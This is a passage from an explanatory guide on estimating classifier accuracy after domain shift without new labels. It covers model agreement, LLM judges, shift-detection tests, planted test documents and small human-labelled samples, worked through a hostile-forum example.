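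Label shift is most plausible when the source and the users stay the same and only time passes, as in the faulty headphones example. Even then, the mix of texts within a class can change. Suppose the forum classifier finds 98 per cent of openly abusive posts but only 10 per cent of sarcastic ones, and one in eleven hostile posts on the old forum is sarcastic, which gives a recall of 0.90. If nine in ten hostile posts on the new forum are sarcastic, and the classifier finds the same share of each kind as before, recall drops to about 0.19. The 400 marked posts then imply a prevalence of about 12 per cent, but the correction still returns 2.3 per cent because it uses the old recall.

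A new genre makes such changes likely. The old recall was measured on kinds of text that may be rare in the new corpus, so a researcher who wants to use the correction has to measure the error rates again on labelled documents from that corpus.

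## Does agreement between models show that they are right?

Without labels from the new corpus, a researcher can run one or more other models on the same documents and compare the answers. Disagreement proves that some answers are wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because models can make the same mistakes.

### What disagreement proves

If each document has one correct label and two classifiers give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, or exactly one if there are only two classes. Together they therefore make at least as many errors as there are documents on which they disagree, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

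Comparing the toxicity detectors from the first section reveals a high error rate without any human labels. Perspective API marked about 0.2 per cent of the chatbot messages as toxic, and HateBERT marked about 87 per cent. They must have disagreed on almost 87 per cent of the messages, so at least one of them mislabelled 43 per cent or more.

Agreement between two classifiers doesn't show that they are right, because they also agree when both make the same mistake. With only two classes, they agree whenever both are wrong. Suppose a second classifier trained on the old forum gives the same label as the first to 9,800 of the 10,000 new posts. Exactly one classifier is wrong on each of the 200 posts where they disagree, but both could be wrong on none of the other 9,800 or on thousands of them. In Reading C, where the first classifier makes 4,800 errors, the second would share at least 4,600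 of them.

Two classifiers will also have high agreement whenever both put nearly everything in one class. If each marks 4 per cent of posts as hostile, they agree on at least 92 per cent of posts, even if they never mark the same one.

### The no-knowledge alarm

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) formalizes the argument from disagreement as a test. The user sets a requirement, for example that every classifier must label more than half of the documents in each class correctly. For every possible true class mix, the test checks whether all the classifiers could meet the requirement, given how many documents each put in each class. If no mix would allow this, at least one classifier fails the requirement.

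With two classes and a 50 per cent requirement, a classifier that marks a share *f* of the documents can pass only if

prevalence < 2*f* and 1 − prevalence < 2(1 − *f*)

Perspective API could pass only if fewer than about 0.4 per cent of the messages were toxic, and HateBERT only if more than about 74 per cent were. These conditions can't both hold, so the alarm fires. It can't identify which detector is at fault, but the human labels showed that both were.

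*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the idea to graders with three possible answers. Its example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders pick the better of two chatbot answers or declare a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. Votes by other human experts served as ground truth, which the alarm does not use.

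| | Answer A better | Answer B better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's grades | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Panel's grades | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Ground truth | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4 correct | 1 of 4 | 9 of 14 | 4 of 7 |
| Panel correct | 2 of 4 | 12 of 14 | 1 of 7 |

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm fires when graders are required to be right on more than 50 per cent of each kind of comparison, but this is inconsistent with the published counts. If the right answers were 3 for A, 18 for B and 4 ties, both graders could have met that requirement. The alarm fires only if the requirement is above two thirds. At 50 per cent, it would have missed a real failure, because GPT-4 was right on only one of the four comparisons that A won, and the panel was right on only one of the seven ties.

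Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm cannot detect a fault that all the classifiers share and can never prove that they work. On the new forum, any number of classifiers that each mark about 4 per cent of posts would pass, because a prevalence below 8 per cent would be consistent with all their results. Outside knowledge makes the test stricter. If the researcher knew that at least 10 per cent of posts were hostile, even a single classifier that marks 4 per cent would fail, because its recall could not exceed 40 per cent.

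### Agreement-on-the-line

Agreement can also be used to estimate accuracy. Earlier work had found that when researchers plot many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on source data, the points often fall close to a straight line. Fitting that line requires labels from the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line, and agreement can be measured without labels. Their simpler method has four steps:

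1. Train several networks for the same task, and measure each one's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two agree on the source data and on the external data.
3. Convert all these shares with the probit function Φ⁻¹ (the inverse of the cumulative bell curve), which makes the relationship straighter, and fit a line to the agreements.
4. Apply the line to each network's source accuracy.

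In symbols, the line from step 3 is

Φ⁻¹(external agreement) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + *b*

Suppose pairs of forum classifiers that agreed on 90 per cent of the old posts agree on 77 per cent of the new ones, and pairs that agreed on 96 per cent now agree on 88 per cent. The line has *a* ≈ 0.9 and *b* ≈ −0.4, and a classifier with 94 per cent accuracy on the old forum has an estimated accuracy of 84 per cent on the new one. A second version of the method also uses the classifier's agreement with each of the others, and needs at least three networks.

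The method depends on the two lines matching. Baek and colleagues found that the lines matched when a line explained at least 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and that when the accuracies did not form a line, the agreements did not either. A researcher can therefore check how closely the agreements fit a line before trusting the estimate. Where the fit was close, the second version's average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. On tissue slides, where the line explained only about a quarter of the variation, the error was 5.5 points.

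Baek and colleagues observed this pattern but do not claim that it is universal. It could easily fail with one-class output. Suppose pairs of classifiers agreed on 90 to 96 per cent of the old posts, and on the new forum each classifier marks about 4 per cent of posts, as in Reading C. Every pair would then agree on at least 92 per cent of the new posts. For a classifier with 94 per cent accuracy on the old posts, the line would give an estimated accuracy of about 92 per cent or higher on the new ones, when its true accuracy would be about 52 per cent. The check on the fit might not reveal this error, because it tests only whether the agreements form a line, not whether the accuracies follow the same line.

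Most of these tests used images and networks trained from scratch. Language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network may make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making such models differ: random starting values for the final layer, a different order of training examples, and different subsets of the training data. Only random starting values reliably made the two lines match.

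The text-classification task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models were trained on one collection of sentence pairs, MNLI, and tested on another, SNLI. With a single base model, the average error in the accuracy estimate was 11.7 per cent of the true accuracy with random starting values, and about 15 per cent with the other two methods. Combining several base models with random starting values reduced the error to between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent, depending on the version used. The fitted line added little, since using the agreement between models as the estimate gave an error of 2.5 per cent, and using average confidence gave 3.8 per cent. The fitted-line method was also unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning, which is a reason not to rely on it for prompted classifiers.

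### How independent are the errors?

A unanimous vote is strong evidence that a label is right if the models make their errors independently. Suppose three models are each right on 80 per cent of documents in a two-class task. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2 per cent of documents and all three are wrong on 0.8 per cent, so their unanimous answers are right 98.5 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, their unanimous answers are right only 80 per cent of the time.

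Even models with independent errors will often agree on the wrong answer if each is usually wrong about the documents in question. If three models each found only 6 per cent of the hostile posts, as the classifier does in Reading C, they would all miss 83 per cent of those posts even with independent errors. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out that when errors are independent, the same pattern of agreement fits two sets of accuracies. For example, three models that are each right 80 per cent of the time produce the same pattern as three that are each right 20 per cent of the time on a test where all the correct labels are swapped. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that a model that is right 30 per cent of the time is as useful as one that is right 70 per cent of the time, because its votes can be reversed. But someone has to know that the model is usually wrong, and that can't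 be learned from agreement alone.

The number of possible wrong answers matters too. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) studies agreement among answers to differently worded versions of the same problem. If errors are spread evenly over at least three wrong answers, any answer given more than a third of the time must be correct. With two wrong answers, the threshold is a half. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, no level of agreement can show that an answer is correct. This is always the case in a two-class task, because each document has only one possible wrong label.

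Language models often choose the same wrong answer even when several are available. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they had the data, architecture and size. Choosing the two best models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

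When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

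Manrique and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that voting does not help. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and a researcher without labels would not know which model was best. The fact that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions also does not support their inference that the models collectively know the answers. If 15 guessers answered four-option questions at random, at least one would be expected to be right on 98.7 per cent of them.

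In two-way choices, wrong answers always match, so what matters is how often models are wrong on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models that judge which of two responses is better. They express the result as an effective number of independent judges,

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors.

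| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier and 5 small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding small models increased the effective number of judges, but the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models. The effective number measures how precisely the judges' average error rate can be estimated, so a higher number does not guarantee a better vote. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote gets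 worse.

When all the models agree on the same wrong answer, no method based on agreement can detect the error. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the chance of this happening the "shared-error floor". Such errors are not always rare. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them.

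### A stronger model as the reference

Even if models of similar ability share their mistakes, a stronger model might detect those of a weaker one. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict a classifier's errors. They gave each language model examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers, then used it to predict whether the classifier's answers in other domains were right. They estimated the classifier's accuracy in each domain as the share of its answers predicted to be right.

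Rammouz and colleagues tested whether this could rank domains by accuracy, using offensive tweets from 15 American cities and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. On the tweets, the best predictor, Gemma 3 12B, had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On the reviews, its correlation was −0.02, and the best predictor, Llama 3.1 8B, reached only 0.39. They attribute the difference partly to the spread of the true accuracies, which was about half as large across product categories as across cities, so small estimation errors changed the order.

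A platform can use a correct ranking to decide which cities to check first. But a researcher with one new forum needs to know how accurate the classifier is on it, and a predictor can rank domains perfectly while overestimating accuracy in all of them.

Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), the method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, estimates the classifier's level of accuracy. It first rescales the scores of a large, broadly trained model so that they are about as spread out as the classifier's. It then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and uses the result in place of the missing labels. It scores each document by how well the classifier's prediction matches this reference. As in ATC, a threshold chosen on labelled source data turns these scores into an accuracy estimate.

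Across 18 image test sets, the average error was 6.5 percentage points, against 6.7 for the next-best method, a variant of COT. With a different reference model, the error rose to 7.3. When the developers replaced the reference model with random probabilities, it was only 8.1, still slightly below ATC's 8.5. Much of the method's performance therefore comes from the classifier's own scores and the threshold. This is a weakness when the classifier confidently assigns texts to a single class. If the classifier gives a veiled insult a 99 per cent probability of being harmless and the stronger model gives it an 80 per cent probability of being hostile, the combined reference still gives "harmless" a 64 per cent probability.

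### Can a language model replace the human annotator?

A simpler option is to have a strong language model label the new corpus and treat its answers as ground truth. The main argument for this is cost. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed model judges because human ratings are expensive and slow to collect. A strong model can also follow the new forum's written rules, whereas a fine-tuned classifier keeps applying the old ones. The strong model's errors may also be quite different from those of a small classifier. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models.

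Evidence also suggests that model judges can match human experts on some questions. On the free-text part of the Colombian benchmark, a language-model judge and legal experts who scored the answers blind both largely reproduced the ranking of the models. Like the results for the error predictors, this supports using the judge to rank models more than to estimate how well each one performs.

If a strong model labelled 2,500 of the 10,000 forum posts as hostile, when the classifier marked only 400, the two would have made at least 2,100 errors between them, and the researcher would have good reason to doubt the original result. If the strong model also labelled about 400, and mostly the same ones, Reading A would become more plausible, because Reading C would then require both models to miss most of the hostility. How much the agreement should reassure the researcher depends on how likely it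 is that both would fail in this way, which the agreement itself does not show. The small models in Kotte's audit, for instance, greatly underestimated the share of tweets opposed to abortion.

A judge can agree closely with human labels and still give inaccurate counts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that matches the ground truth on a share *r* of items can misstate the share of items in a category by as much as 1 − *r*. If 2.3 per cent of posts are hostile, a judge that is right on 95 per cent of them could report 7.3 per cent, more than three times the true share.

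Using the judge's labels to measure another model's accuracy causes a related problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge counts a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake. Judges also underestimate stronger models, because they mark some correct answers as wrong.

A more modest aim is to use the judge to reduce the number of human labels, by checking a random sample of its answers and correcting for its errors. Dorner and colleagues show that the saving is limited even with unlimited model labels. At best, the judge makes each human label worth

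1 / (1 − *c*²)

labels, where *c* is the correlation between the classifier being right and the judge agreeing with it. They prove that this is at most two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

An old classifier checked by a current language model may be such a case, but the number of human labels saved depends on what the researcher is trying to find out. Suppose the judge is right on 95 per cent of posts, whether or not the classifier is right. Each human label would then give as much information as about five without the judge in Reading C, where the classifier's accuracy is 52 per cent, but about 1.4 in Reading A, where it is 97.8 per cent.

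Later work confirms that some human labels are still necessary. In the simulations of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), confidence intervals based on raw counts usually contained the true value far less often than intended, while intervals corrected with human labels contained it at close to the intended rate.

Reusing a judge's error rates from an earlier study would save more labels, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that this works only if the rates stay the same for each new model the judge evaluates. They would also have to stay the same for each new forum, as they would for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

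## Which checks are worth running before anyone labels the new text?

Several checks need no labels from the new corpus, and some can expose a failing classifier within hours. A check is useful if its result would probably differ depending on which explanation is true. Suppose a check raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time when recall has collapsed and 10 per cent of the time when it is intact. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a collapse by eight, and a pass divides them by 4.5. If an alarm were equally likely in both cases, the researcher would learn nothing from the result.

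### Detecting a shift

A two-sample test estimates how likely it is that two samples from the same source would differ as much as these do. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared ways of applying such tests to image sets they had altered, for instance by rotating images, adding noise or removing examples of one class. The best method overall compared the classifier's class probabilities on old and new images. It detected 47 per cent of the shifts with 100 new images and 79 per cent with 10,000. Another method trains a second classifier on half of each collection to tell old images from new, then checks whether that classifier beats guessing on the remaining images. It detected 21 and 67 per cent of the shifts at the same sample sizes.

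When a classifier puts nearly all the new text in one class, we already know that a test comparing its predictions on balanced source text and the new text will find a difference. The forum classifier marked 46 per cent of posts in its balanced source test set and 4 per cent on the new forum. With just 50 posts from each, that would be about 23 marked posts against two, which is a highly significant difference. But the figures are the same under Readings A, B and C, so the test cannot help us choose between them.

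A shift may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and ran it on the same objects photographed from the other. Their tests detected the change, but accuracy did not fall. In text, larger shifts sometimes do accompany worse performance. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) followed a classifier of shopping-related sentences for about three years and reports that the classifier did worse in months when the text differed more from its development data. However, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from deployed systems that measures of shift correlate only weakly with lost accuracy.

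Finding no shift does not show that the classifier works on the new text. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only 10 per cent of the images, their best method detected 54 per cent of the shifts with 1,000 images, so a test could easily miss a new kind of insult in a tenth of the posts. Under concept shift, the correct labels change but the texts may not, so a test that compares texts may have nothing to detect.

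The second classifier is more useful for showing what is new. Rabanser and colleagues ran one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and looked at the test images it most confidently told apart from the training images. Many were sixes written at a slightly different slant. On the forum, the posts it most confidently picks out might contain unfamiliar slang or quoted messages, which the researcher can test directly.

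### Tests aimed at harmful shifts

The Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) proposed in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, measures how firmly the source data determine the classifier's answers on new data:

1. Train a new classifier to match the original on the source data but contradict it wherever possible on a small sample of new texts.
2. Train up to four more, each on the new texts that the earlier ones failed to contradict. Record the share of new texts that at least one of them contradicted.
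3. Repeat the procedure 100 times with held-out source texts in place of the new ones. Raise an alarm if the share for the new texts exceeds 95 per cent of these shares.

Matching the source data takes priority. With 50 new texts, each contradiction counts 1/51 as much as one source text, so all 50 together cannot outweigh one extra error on the source data.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the Detectron on three shifts that had reduced accuracy. With ten new examples, it raised an alarm in 37 per cent of trials on re-collected photographs, 97 per cent on tissue slides from another hospital and 24 per cent on heart-disease records. The best older methods did so in 33, 42 and 15 per cent. A version that measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are, instead of how often they disagree, raised an alarm in 92 to 100 per cent of trials with 50 examples.

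None of these tests used text, and the method assumes covariate shift. On the new forum, friendly posts about an unfamiliar hobby might set off the alarm because the source data contain few similar posts. Veiled insults worded like harmless source posts might not set it off, because any classifier that matches the source data will label them harmless. An alarm is therefore a reason to distrust the old accuracy figure, but it does not show that the classifier is missing hostile posts.

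*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor method, D3M, which aims to avoid false alarms over harmless shifts. D3M replaces the retraining with random variations of the classifier's last layer. It raised few alarms on hospital records from successive half-years, where accuracy barely changed. But its results varied widely on small samples. With 20 heart-disease records, its detection rate averaged 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points between runs.

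*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that assumes accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin unless the data show otherwise. A small model trained on labelled source data estimates the probability that each of the classifier's answers is right, using 12 measures of the classifier's output, such as its confidence and the gap between its two highest scores. The filter then compares the average of these probabilities on old and new data and returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

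In nearly 29,000 experiments with satellite images, the filter never approved a dataset where accuracy had dropped by more than three percentage points. It was also right 93 per cent of the time on online comments, but only for comments from the same source as the training data. Pouget and colleagues prove a limit on false approvals that holds only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated on the new data, or if the user knows how far off they are. They also exclude label shift. Since the filter uses only the classifier's scores, it would give the same result for the forum in all three readings. The classifier's average confidence is 97 per cent, so that result would probably be "suitable", even in Reading C.

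### Planting documents of known class

A more direct test of recall is to add documents whose class is known. For example, a researcher could write 50 hostile posts in the style of the new forum, add them to the collection and count how many the classifier marks as hostile.

If the classifier finds five of the planted posts, its recall on posts of this kind is probably between 3 and 22 per cent. If its recall were still 90 per cent, finding so few would be practically impossible. Reading A would then be hard to defend, provided that the planted posts really are hostile and no subtler than real ones.

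If the classifier finds 45 of the 50 planted posts, the conclusion is weaker, as the earlier sarcasm example shows. In that example, the classifier found 98 per cent of openly abusive posts and 10 per cent of sarcastic ones. If 46 of the planted posts are openly abusive and four are sarcastic, it should find about 45. But if nine in ten hostile posts on the forum are sarcastic, its real recall is only about 0.19.

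Ten planted hostile posts would be enough to tell a recall of 0.90 from 0.10, since a classifier with a recall of 0.90 would find five or fewer of them only about once in 600 tries. Any further posts should add variety, such as threats, insults, sarcasm, long posts, and replies that quote someone else. The researcher should also plant harmless posts, because a classifier that marks every post as hostile would find all the hostile ones.

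*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a published test of this kind, exposed a classifier that labelled almost everything harmless. The researchers wrote 3,728 short test posts covering 29 types of hateful and non-hateful content. Five annotators labelled each post, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. The table shows the share of posts that each of four classifiers labelled correctly.

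| Classifier | Hateful posts | Non-hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| SiftNinja (commercial) | 9.0% | 86.6% |
| Perspective API (commercial) | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| BERT, first training set | 75.5% | 36.0% |
| BERT, second training set | 65.5% | 48.5% |

SiftNinja marked about 10 per cent of the posts as hateful, when 69 per cent were. It marked a larger share of the non-hateful posts (13.4 per cent) than of the hateful ones, partly because it flagged harmless uses of slurs.

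A classifier that passes a test like this can still do badly on other kinds of text. Perspective API found nearly 90 per cent of the hateful test posts, but only 2.7 per cent of the toxic chatbot messages in the ToxicChat study. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the studies used different Perspective scores and cut-offs. But the test posts averaged nine words and most of the hateful ones were blunt, while chatbot messages may be longer or less direct. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness.

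A language model can write planted documents quickly, but it may write poor examples of the class that matters. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used generated conversations to test Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping chatbot conversations by topic. They generated 19,476 ordinary conversations on known topics and a similar number on harmful ones. Clio assigned 94 per cent of the ordinary conversations to the right category but only 84 per cent of the harmful ones. They attribute the gap partly to the generating model's evasiveness, which made the harmful conversations less realistic. If a hostility classifier missed similarly unrealistic examples, a tester could wrongly conclude that its recall had fallen.

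Planted documents can also differ from real ones in ways that reveal they were planted. In the Chinese search collection of *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), a simple rule based on date format, clean text and length identified 90.5 per cent of the planted documents with no false positives. After the developers matched the formats, the rule found none. One way to avoid such differences is to take real posts from the new forum and change only the few words that determine whether they are hostile. HateCheck contains pairs like this, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants".

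### Changing only the format

If the researcher suspects that formatting or length is misleading the classifier, they can change that feature without changing the meaning. They might remove signatures and quoted replies, cut long posts to the usual length on the old forum, or delete the forum's name. If many labels flip, the classifier depends on something it should ignore. The flips alone do not show which label is right.

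Using labelled posts from the old forum avoids this problem. The researcher takes 200 hostile posts, gives them the new forum's layout and runs the classifier again. If recall falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the layout alone is enough to make the classifier miss most hostile posts. If recall stays at 0.90, the layout is probably not a problem, but the classifier could still fail on the new forum's wording, topics or types of hostility.

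HateCheck includes a similar test for spelling. The second BERT classifier found 65.5 per cent of hateful posts overall, but only 37.6 per cent of those with extra spaces between letters. A forum whose users disguise words to get past filters would therefore look less hateful than it is.

It also matters whether the difference comes from the users or from the way the posts were collected. Leest and colleagues describe a music service that uses a model to predict which customers will cancel. Recorded listening may drop because customers lose interest, or because a database fault fills in zeros. When they simulated a real loss of interest, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 to within 0.01 on average. When they simulated the fault, the error was 0.16, worse than assuming no change. A text scraper that cuts off posts or drops line breaks could cause similar errors, and comparing a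 few dozen collected posts with the original web pages would reveal the problem.

### Trying out both labels

SUDO, a method from medical AI, tests which label fits a group of documents better. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *SUDO*. For the forum, it would work like this:

1. Run the classifier and group the new posts by hostility score.
2. Take a sample from one group, such as the posts with the lowest scores, and temporarily label them all "hostile". Add an equal number of posts from the old forum that are known to be harmless.
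3. Train a new classifier to separate the two sets, and measure its AUC on other labelled posts from the old forum.
4. Repeat with the same sample labelled "harmless", this time adding known hostile posts.
5. Compare the two results. A large difference suggests that most of the sample belongs to the class whose temporary label worked better. A small one suggests a mixture.

In Reading A, almost all the unmarked posts are harmless, so the "harmless" label should work much better than the other label. In Reading C, 49 per cent of the unmarked posts are hostile, so the two labels should work about equally well.

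Kiyasseh and colleagues found that the difference closely tracked the share of positive cases in each group. The absolute correlation was 0.76 to 0.84 for two classifiers of skin images and 0.95 for clinical notes from the same source as the training data. The method also worked on product reviews from other domains, even after they deliberately made the classifier overconfident. It became less reliable in simulations where they drastically changed how the two classes related to each other.

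SUDO can detect only hostility that resembles the old kind, because its last measurement uses posts from the old forum. If veiled insults resemble harmless old posts, a classifier trained with the "harmless" label will still perform well. The new classifiers may also learn to tell the forums apart instead of the classes, because every post with a temporary label comes from the new forum. Both would then do poorly on old posts, and the small difference between them would look like the result of a mixture of classes. A large difference in favour of "harmless" is therefore evidence against widespread hostility of the familiar kind, but a small difference is hard to interpret.

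### Comparing predictions with outside facts

Sometimes a researcher can check a classifier's predictions against a known fact that should correlate with the correct label. Kiyasseh and colleagues used a classifier to estimate from doctors' notes how much illness limited cancer patients' daily lives. They had no labels for the new notes, but they knew how long the patients had lived. Patients classified as less limited survived for a median of 1.87 years, compared with 0.68 years for those classified as more limited. Among patients with known labels, the medians were 2.07 and 0.95 years. This comparison excluded 3,729 patients with intermediate scores, whose predictions they considered unreliable.

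On the forum, the researcher could compare threads that moderators locked for abuse with ordinary ones. If the error rates are the same in both, the predicted-share equation gives

difference in predicted share = (recall − false positive rate) × difference in prevalence

Suppose 80 per cent of posts in the locked threads are hostile, and 20 per cent in a set of heated but open threads. With a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, the classifier should mark about 72 per cent of the first group as hostile and 20 per cent of the second. With Reading C's recall of 0.06, it would mark about 5 and 3 per cent. The locked threads have the higher share in both cases, so the researcher has to check the size of the difference.

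An outside fact used to check the classifier must not depend on the classifier's output. If moderators locked threads because the same software had flagged them, agreement between the locks and the labels would be circular. A match in the overall class share is much weaker evidence than agreement on individual threads, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

### What to run first, and what remains open

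The cheapest checks only require running the existing classifier again or sorting its output, so a sensible order is:

1. Compare the collected posts with the originals, and the predictions with known events.
2. Change the format of new posts, and give labelled old posts the new format.
3. Plant hostile and harmless posts, after other people have confirmed their labels.
4. Train the extra models for SUDO or the Detectron, if the earlier checks have not already revealed a failure.

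The suitability filter also takes little effort to run, but it adds little when the classifier is suspected of assigning high confidence to wrong labels. For a one-class output, a shift test is needed only to find unusual posts for the third step.

A classifier can pass all of these checks and still miss most of the hostility. On the forum where nine in ten hostile posts are sarcastic, it may find the planted abuse, give the same results when the layout changes, and mark far more posts in threads locked for open abuse. If the sarcastic posts read like harmless source posts, SUDO and the Detectron may not detect a problem either. With 400 posts marked, there would then be about 1,190 hostile posts, and the classifier would have missed about 970 of them, compared with 22 in Reading A. Someone has to read a sample of the unmarked posts to tell this situation from Reading A.

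## How does a small human-labelled sample separate a real difference from a failing model?

Suppose people read 100 of the 9,600 posts that the forum classifier left unmarked. In Reading A, where the forum is friendly and the classifier works, only 22 of the 9,600 are hostile, so the readers will probably find none. They should find about ten on the forum full of sarcasm, about 23 in Reading B and about 49 in Reading C. The classifier marked 400 posts in every case, but 100 labels are enough to tell most of these cases apart.

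Labelling 100 of the marked posts instead would help much less, because precision varies less between the three readings and is highest in Reading C, where the classifier performs worst.

### Measuring the three unknowns

With labels from both the marked and the unmarked posts, the researcher no longer has to borrow error rates from the source domain, but can estimate all three unknowns of the predicted-share equation on the new forum. Let *f* be the predicted share, *m* the share of marked posts that are truly hostile, and *u* the share of unmarked posts that are truly hostile. Then

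prevalence = *f* × *m* + (1 − *f*) × *u*

recall = *f* × *m* / prevalence

false positive rate = *f* × (1 − *m*) / (1 − prevalence)

If readers find 62 hostile posts among 100 marked ones and 23 among 100 unmarked ones, prevalence is 0.04 × 0.62 + 0.96 × 0.23, or about 25 per cent. Recall is 0.025 / 0.246, or 0.10, and the false positive rate is 0.02. These figures match Reading B. The calculation makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it does assume that the researcher picked the posts at random within each group and that the readers labelled them correctly.

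If the readers find no hostile posts among the 100 sampled unmarked posts, Readings B and C are practically impossible. But up to about 3 per cent of all unmarked posts could still be hostile, in which case recall could be as low as 0.4. Estimating recall more precisely would take more labels.

### Four patterns and what they mean

| What the labelled sample shows | Likely explanation | Next step |
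|---|---|---|
| Recall and false positive rate close to their source values, but a different prevalence | The corpus really differs | Keep the classifier and correct its predicted share |
| Recall for one class far below its source value, with missed documents scoring like non-members | The classifier's rule does not carry over | Stop using the output for that class, or retrain on text from the new corpus |
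| Many errors at the current cut-off, but members of the class still mostly score higher than non-members | The scores have drifted | Choose a new cut-off, then test it on other labelled documents |
| Annotators disagree with each other, or cannot fit documents into the categories | The categories do not suit the new text, a form of concept shift | Rewrite the rules and label again before judging the classifier |

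The researcher also needs the classifier's score for each labelled post to tell whether the cut-off is misplaced or the classifier's rule has stopped working. If hostile posts nearly always score higher than harmless ones, a lower cut-off will recover most of the missed posts. In the ISOT audit, for example, DistilBERT ranked articles well but marked four in five as fake. If hostile and harmless posts get similar scores, changing the cut-off won't separate them.

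Several of these patterns can occur together. In reading B, prevalence is lower than in the balanced source test (25 per cent instead of 50) and recall has collapsed. The classifier marked 46 per cent of posts in the source test. With its old error rates and the new prevalence it would have marked 24 per cent, and the loss of recall reduces this to 4. How much of the 42-point drop we attribute to each change depends on which we apply first. If we lower prevalence first, the friendlier forum accounts for 22 points and the failing classifier for 20, but if we lower recall first, the forum accounts for two and the classifier for 40. It's therefore better to report the new prevalence and recall than to divide the drop between them.

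### From party manifestos to parliamentary speeches

Osnabrügge, Ash and Morelli (2021) did this kind of check on a large scale in *Cross-Domain Topic Classification for Political Texts*. They trained a logistic regression classifier, based on words and short phrases, on 115,410 statements from English-language party manifestos that Manifesto Project coders had labelled by topic. They then ran it on 290,456 speeches given in the New Zealand Parliament between 1987 and 2002.

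To check the results, the researchers hired the person who had coded New Zealand's manifestos for the project. This coder labelled a random sample of 4,165 speeches under the same rules, seeing only the text and not the date or the speaker's name. The work took 52.5 hours, or about 45 seconds per speech.

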